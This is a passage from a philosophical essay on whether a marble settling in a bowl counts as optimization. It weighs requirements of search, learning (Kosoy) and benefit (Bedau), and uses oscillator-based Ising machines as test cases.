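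Wentworth's one-pass program shows that a system can optimize, in the ordinary sense, without converging. Whether convergence is enough for optimization is a separate question, so people who agree that the program optimizes can still disagree about whether the ball does.

Algebra is also a difficult case for anyone who says optimization requires search, because it reaches the answer without trying alternatives. Wentworth also described a system that tests many options at once and picks the best, which clearly searches but has no estimate that gradually improves. These methods have little in common except the kind of problem they solve. One participant suggested using "maximize" for finding the highest value by any method and "optimize" for improving step by step. That would resolve the difficulty for Flint, but much of the mathematics now called optimization would no longer count as optimization.

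### Agency as optimization plus learning

Vanessa Kosoy argued that Flint's essay had left out learning, in a review that won a prize in LessWrong's *2020 Review*. In her view, agency equals optimization plus learning, and an agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

Suppose a room has two buttons, and one of them delivers a reward every time. In half of the possible rooms it is the left button, and in the other half the right. A machine that always presses the left button for 50 rounds collects 50 rewards in some rooms and none in the others, or 25 on average. A machine that switches after a failure collects 50 or 49. Kosoy says that this ability is implicit in the definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up how well an agent does in every computable environment:

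intelligence = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments count for more.

The marble appears to fit Kosoy's description in one respect, because it reaches the bottom of bowls it has never been in before. But it responds in the same way everywhere, which works only if the surface is smooth enough. If a ridge stops it, the same ridge will stop it on the thousandth attempt, because nothing that happens to the marble improves its later performance.

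Kosoy uses learning to separate the ball from agents, but still counts it as an optimizer. If we talk only about the risks of optimization, the review says, we have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. We even have to include a bubble of altered vacuum that spreads through space after a particle accelerator accident. These dangers call for very different solutions from the dangers of AI.

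Requiring optimization to involve learning would exclude far too much. The square-root program takes the same steps each time it runs. A chess engine with a fixed way of evaluating positions can search millions of moves and play no better in its next game. The condition would also exclude the one-pass program.

Kosoy and Flint disagree more directly about which concept is useful for AI. Flint's essay places optimizing systems between AI systems in general and agents, but its example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent is a tree. Kosoy asks for an example that is an AI, and doubts that such AIs form an important class. Kosoy thinks powerful systems are dangerous because agency can arise in them even when nobody designed it. That may be true, but it is an argument about where to direct research, and the ball could still be an optimizing system.

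### Bedau's condition of value

Bedau concludes that a marble settling in a bowl, water running downhill and a pendulum coming to rest lack something other than complicated machinery, and that at least part of what they lack is value. A woodpecker benefits from hunting for grubs, and the people using a steam engine benefit when a governor steadies it. The marble, the water and the pendulum need not benefit anyone or anything.

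To test this, he adds value to the marble without changing how it moves:

- **The organ.** Imagine an animal with something like a marble and bowl inside it as part of its sense of balance. The animal stays upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom, which is good for the animal.
- **The instrument.** Imagine people who put a marble and bowl on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. Knowing this is useful to them.

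In both cases the marble rolls and settles as before, but the marble and bowl now have a function. Bedau sees them as parts of larger goal-directed systems that include the animal or the people using the instrument. He doesn't say that the marble and bowl have become goal-directed by themselves.

Bedau anticipates the objection that the organ has a goal because the larger system is complex. He replies that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could also contain something that merely settles into equilibrium, and neither the part nor the whole would have a goal. This shows that being part of something complicated isn't enough. But the organ also differs from anything in that solar system because the animal presumably moves its body in response to the marble's position. This causal connection would remain even if staying upright were bad for the animal, perhaps because predators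 could see it more easily. We can't tell from Bedau's examples whether the marble gets its function from the causal connection or from the benefit to the animal.

In Bedau's account, something is good for a creature only if the creature has interests of its own and the thing promotes them, whatever anyone else thinks. He rejects the weaker view that a system has a goal whenever an observer takes an interest in it. Water is good for a plant, even though the plant has no attitude to water. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a supply of water, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. Bedau thinks that whether a plant is flourishing can be investigated in the ordinary way, so he doesn't accept that an account based on value must be subjective.

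Benefit is easy to distinguish from interest in the case of the plant, but harder in the case of the instrument. Someone who merely likes to see a marble return to the bottom of a bowl gets a little pleasure from it, which is presumably a small benefit. Bedau needs to explain why that pleasure doesn't give the marble a function when measuring a table does. He could say that the measurement serves some further goal, but then his account would use goals to explain goals.

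Requiring optimization to benefit someone has more serious problems. The requirement can accommodate harmful processes, since a disease can be terrible for people and still benefit the bacteria. But suppose a factory's control software has a sign error and tries one setting after another until it finds the most expensive way to run the machines. This benefits no one, yet the software optimizes just as effectively as the correct version would. A defender could require only that the software was supposed to benefit someone. Whether it optimizes would then depend on what its makers intended, and one of two identical programs could fail to count as an optimizer because it came about by accident.

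Bedau accepts that outside facts can make this kind of difference, and says that a system's causal dynamics alone don't determine whether its behaviour is goal-directed. That is reasonable for functions, since a stone can become a paperweight without changing internally when someone puts it on their papers. It is much less reasonable for optimization in Flint's sense, which is supposed to be a physical process that we can recognize in a sealed chamber.

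### Machines that compute by settling

Some engineers build devices that solve optimization problems by settling into equilibrium, which makes them a good test of all these requirements. Many of them are *Ising machines*, named after a model of magnetism. The model has a set of variables called spins, each either +1 or −1, and an energy:

H = sum over linked pairs of Jᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are two linked spins, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. To use the machine, an engineer chooses the links so that the lowest-energy arrangement of spins is the answer to some problem. According to *Accelerating Distributed Digital Ising Machines* (2026), Lucas showed how to translate all 21 problems on a famous list of hard problems into this form.

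Bowring, Anderdson and Tiffany (2025), in *An Electronic Ising Machine*, built a small example on a breadboard, a board for trying out circuits. Resistors link the third of its four electronic oscillators to each of the others. The problem is to divide the oscillators into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each oscillator has one of two spins, which marks its group, so there are 16 possible assignments. If each link has a strength of 1, the energy is 3 when all four spins are the same. When the third spin differs from the rest, all three links run between the groups and the energy is −3, the lowest possible.

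In the circuit, an oscillator's phase, meaning how far it is through its cycle, represents its spin. Linked oscillators push each other out of step. If φᵢ is the phase of oscillator i and K is a constant, then:

rate of change of φᵢ = K × sum over j of Jᵢⱼ sin(φᵢ − φⱼ)

E = K × sum over linked pairs of Jᵢⱼ cos(φᵢ − φⱼ)

Calculus shows that each phase moves down the slope of E, so E can only fall until the phases stop changing relative to each other. When linked oscillators are exactly half a cycle apart, each cosine is −1 and E is as low as it can be. The breadboard circuit settled with the third oscillator out of step with the other three. If someone disturbs one phase, the circuit returns to the same division. It is therefore an optimizing system in Flint's sense and works by the same principle as a bead in thick oil.

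Results from four oscillators don't prove much about harder problems. Bowring and colleagues also made a board with eight, but part of it arrived too late for proper benchmarks. A simulated network of 100 oscillators came close to the best division but didn't reach it. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) reports that another type of machine solved problems with 1,440 spins over 1,000 times faster than ordinary processors, but that such prototypes often can't achieve the same speed-up on larger problems because of the overhead of moving data on and off them.

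Ising machines can get stuck, like a marble in a tray of hollows. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) add random noise to help a machine escape, and report in *Integrated Hardware Annealing based on Langevin Dynamics for Ising Machines* that it then reaches the lowest energy 86.5% of the time. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that these machines also need to lose energy, for the same reason the marble does.

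It isn't obvious whether physical settling is search. *Accelerating Distributed Digital Ising Machines* says that the variables together search for low-energy states, and *Statistical Landscape Exploration and Weak-Field Defects in Selective Oscillator Ising Machines* (2026) describes search that a physical network of oscillators carries out directly. Bowring and colleagues put "search" in quotation marks. If a noisy Ising machine searches, then so does a marble in a shaken tray; otherwise, a machine can solve hard optimization problems without searching.

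We also can't exclude these machines for lacking the corrective loop of a computer program, because at least one of them has such a loop. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* describes a device that sends signals round a loop of light and electronics about every 20 nanoseconds until they settle at a fixed point. Repeating the loop makes the result less sensitive to noise, which is the same advantage Flint's program has over a one-pass calculation.

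Bedau's account fits the way people use Ising machines. A piece of magnetic material cooling on a shelf may settle into a low-energy arrangement without benefiting anyone. An Ising machine that settles in a similar way might give an airline a better crew schedule. Only the machine has a function, even if the same equation describes both.

It is hard to believe that a system minimizes something only if someone benefits from the result. Suppose a technician leaves an Ising machine running over a weekend with the links between its oscillators set at random. Nobody wants the answer, but the oscillators still settle into a low-energy arrangement. If someone needs that answer on Monday, it would be strange to say that the machine started optimizing only then, or that it had been optimizing all weekend because of what happened later.

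An even simpler example comes from the principle of least power dissipation. Vadlamani and colleagues credit an early version of it to the physical chemist Lars Onsager. When 3 amps of current reach two parallel resistors of 1 and 2 ohms, 2 amps flow through the first and 1 amp through the second, producing 6 watts of heat. Any other split would produce more heat, such as 6.75 watts for an equal split. Aifer and colleagues cite behaviour of this kind when they say that physical systems naturally perform optimization. Engineers who build such hardware have a reason to describe physics this way, so their wording isn't strong evidence. It matters more that the devices find the same answers as optimization algorithms. If the circuit is only a tool that engineers use to optimize, then so is a computer running gradient descent.

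### The ball, the gas, the tree and the program

The table applies the three requirements to the main examples.

| System | Does it search? | Does it learn? | Does it benefit something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Only if following a slope counts | No | Only when something uses it |
| Gas in an insulated box | No | No | Only when something uses it |
| Tree | Only if trial and error counts | Probably not | Yes, the tree itself |
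| Square-root program | Only if following a slope counts | No | Yes, if someone wants the answer |

The tree is the least certain case. It sends out roots in many directions and grows more of them where they find water and nutrients, which resembles trial and error. It also adjusts its growth to the light it gets. These are responses to its surroundings, but it isn't clear that a tree gets better at responding.

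Requiring search classifies the ball and the program the same way, so it can't explain why people treat them differently. Ngo's broader requirement of computation does separate them, but it probably excludes both the tree and evolution. Requiring benefit is the only criterion that sorts all four examples as most people would, at least while nobody is using the ball or the gas. It can't replace convergence, though, because rain benefits a tree without optimizing anything.

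There is no clear reason to put computation and benefit in the same concept by saying that a converging system optimizes if it either computes or benefits something. This rule would include the program even when nobody wanted its answer, and the tree even though it doesn't compute. But it would also include the bead on its wire whenever someone needs the square root of two and looks at the ruler.
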